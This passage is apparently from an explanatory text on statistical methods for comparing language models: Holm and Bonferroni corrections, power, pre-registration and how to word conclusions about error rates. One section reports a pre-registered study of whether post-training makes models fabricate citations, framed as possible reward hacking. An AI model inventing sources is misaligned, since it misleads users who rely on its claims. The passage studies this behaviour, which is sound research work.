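Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally reliable and the tester checks each pair at the 5% level, about two pairs (45 × 0.05 = 2.25) will differ significantly by chance. A leaderboard limited to the largest gaps is likely to show those pairs.

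The Bonferroni correction tests every pair at 0.05/45, or about 0.001. *Holm's correction* gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs.
3. If it passes, compare the next one with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs left.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails. That pair and all later ones are not significant.

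Four models make six pairs. With invented p-values, the correction works like this:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | Yes |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | No, stop |
| 0.200 | 0.0083 | – | No |
| 0.600 | 0.0083 | – | No |

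Without a correction four pairs would be significant, with Bonferroni one, and with Holm three.

The protection holds for any number k of truly equal pairs. When the procedure first reaches one of them, at least k p-values remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k pairs has a p-value that low is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report, as *evalci* did with its 36 pairs.

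A correction for multiple comparisons also makes the test less sensitive. With ten models, detecting a fall from 60% to 55% at the strictest threshold takes about 3,280 assertions per model, compared with 1,530 without the correction. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, covered 37 models, which make 666 pairs. With 100 cases, correcting for all 666 pairs raised the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

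Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models shows the same loss. Correction by either Bonferroni or Holm cut the number of significant pairs from five to three. The models answered between 23.8% and 29.1% of the 1,497 questions correctly. The paired standard error of 1.28 points implies a minimum detectable effect of about 4.8 points at the Bonferroni threshold, almost the whole gap between the best and worst models. One of the three remaining pairs was borderline, with a p-value of 0.0034 under the mixed model, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

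A tester with one main question can avoid most of this loss of power by choosing one pair of models and one rate as the main comparison before seeing any results. That test can use the full 5% level, and Holm's correction then applies to the remaining pairs, which are secondary findings. A plan for comparing conditional error rates should also fix the instructions about abstaining, how to grade hedged and vague answers, the number of questions and any equivalence margin.

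### A pre-registered null result

Publishing such a plan before collecting data is called *pre-registration*. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is a pre-registered study of whether post-training, the tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant, leads models to invent sources. The registered plan included the hypotheses, statistical models, exclusion rules, Holm corrections, and a title to use for each experiment if its result was null.

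One hypothesis was that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about real but obscure works, where a model is most likely to invent a source. This would be an *interaction*, meaning that the size of one effect (post-training) depends on something else (how obscure the work is). Twelve versions of open models answered 900 questions. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of responses with a fake citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after its final stage. But the rise was not clearly steeper than for well-known works. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew by a factor 1.09 times as large for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21, Holm-adjusted p = 0.36).

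Naboulsi reported this as a null result, not as a trend in the predicted direction. The registered plan had a power of 97.5% with 23 model versions, but the study ran only 12, which reduced the power to 73%, or 54% at the strictest Holm threshold. Naboulsi therefore wrote that the experiment had too little power to settle the question.

Three more versions, added under a rule fixed before they produced any data, raised the power to 83%, or 69% at the strictest threshold. The interaction was again not significant, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction, at 0.93 (interval 0.86 to 1.01). Naboulsi reported this second non-significant result as evidence against the hypothesis, but noted that the power at the strictest threshold was still below 80%. The interval is more informative than the power because it excludes more than a 1% steeper rise in the odds per stage.

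Both power figures use the effect size from the registration. Power calculated from the observed effect would add no information, because it follows directly from the p-value.

Naboulsi's paper also records departures from the plan and mistakes in earlier versions. One draft coded the training stage in two ways and reported whichever result was significant, which would have raised the false-positive rate from 5% to as much as 9.75%. A test of whether the AI judge had treated the prompts differently over time gave a p-value of 0.04 partway through grading and 0.12 at the end. Someone who stopped at the first significant result would have reported a problem that the full data did not support.

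Naboulsi's main measure is an overall error rate, because it counts a response without citations as not fabricated. The raw models cited sources in 5% to 21% of their responses, and the fully trained ones in 76% to 84%. Much of the rise in fabrication may therefore come from the trained models citing sources more often, and the study's main result does not show how much the conditional error rate rose.

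### Wording the conclusion

A conclusion should name the rate it describes and say what the test could not rule out. Gurram names the rate in a summary of the monitor for tool-using agents, writing that it "reduces wrong answers mainly by abstaining". For a small check of the AI judge, Naboulsi insists on the wording "no detectable differentiality at this power" instead of "proven non-differential".

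The table gives similar wording for six patterns of results. It assumes that the tester fixed every margin in advance.

| Result | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error significantly lower. Conditional error neither significantly different nor equivalent (models A and B). | "B gave false answers to fewer questions. Its claims may be more reliable, but the 95% interval runs from 12 points better to 2 points worse." | "B's claims are more reliable." "B's claims are no more reliable than A's." |
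| Overall error significantly lower. Conditional error equivalent within 3 points (Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o). | "Opus gave fewer false answers mainly because it answered fewer questions. The conditional error rates differ by less than 3 points." | "Opus is more reliable when it answers." "The two models give the same answers." |
| Conditional error significantly lower. Overall error not significantly different. | "The new model's claims are false less often on questions like these." | "Users will see fewer false answers." |
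| Conditional error 1 to 3 points lower (95% interval), with a margin of 5 points. | "The new model's claims are slightly more reliable, by less than the margin that matters here." | "There is no difference." "The new model is much more reliable." |
| Overall error significantly lower. Conditional error significantly higher. | "The new model gives fewer false answers, but a claim it does make is more likely to be false." | "The new model is more truthful." |
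| Smallest p-value among 45 pairs is 0.02, or 0.90 after Holm's correction. | "No pair differed significantly after correction. This pair could be tested again on new questions." | "One model is significantly more reliable than the other (p = 0.02)." |
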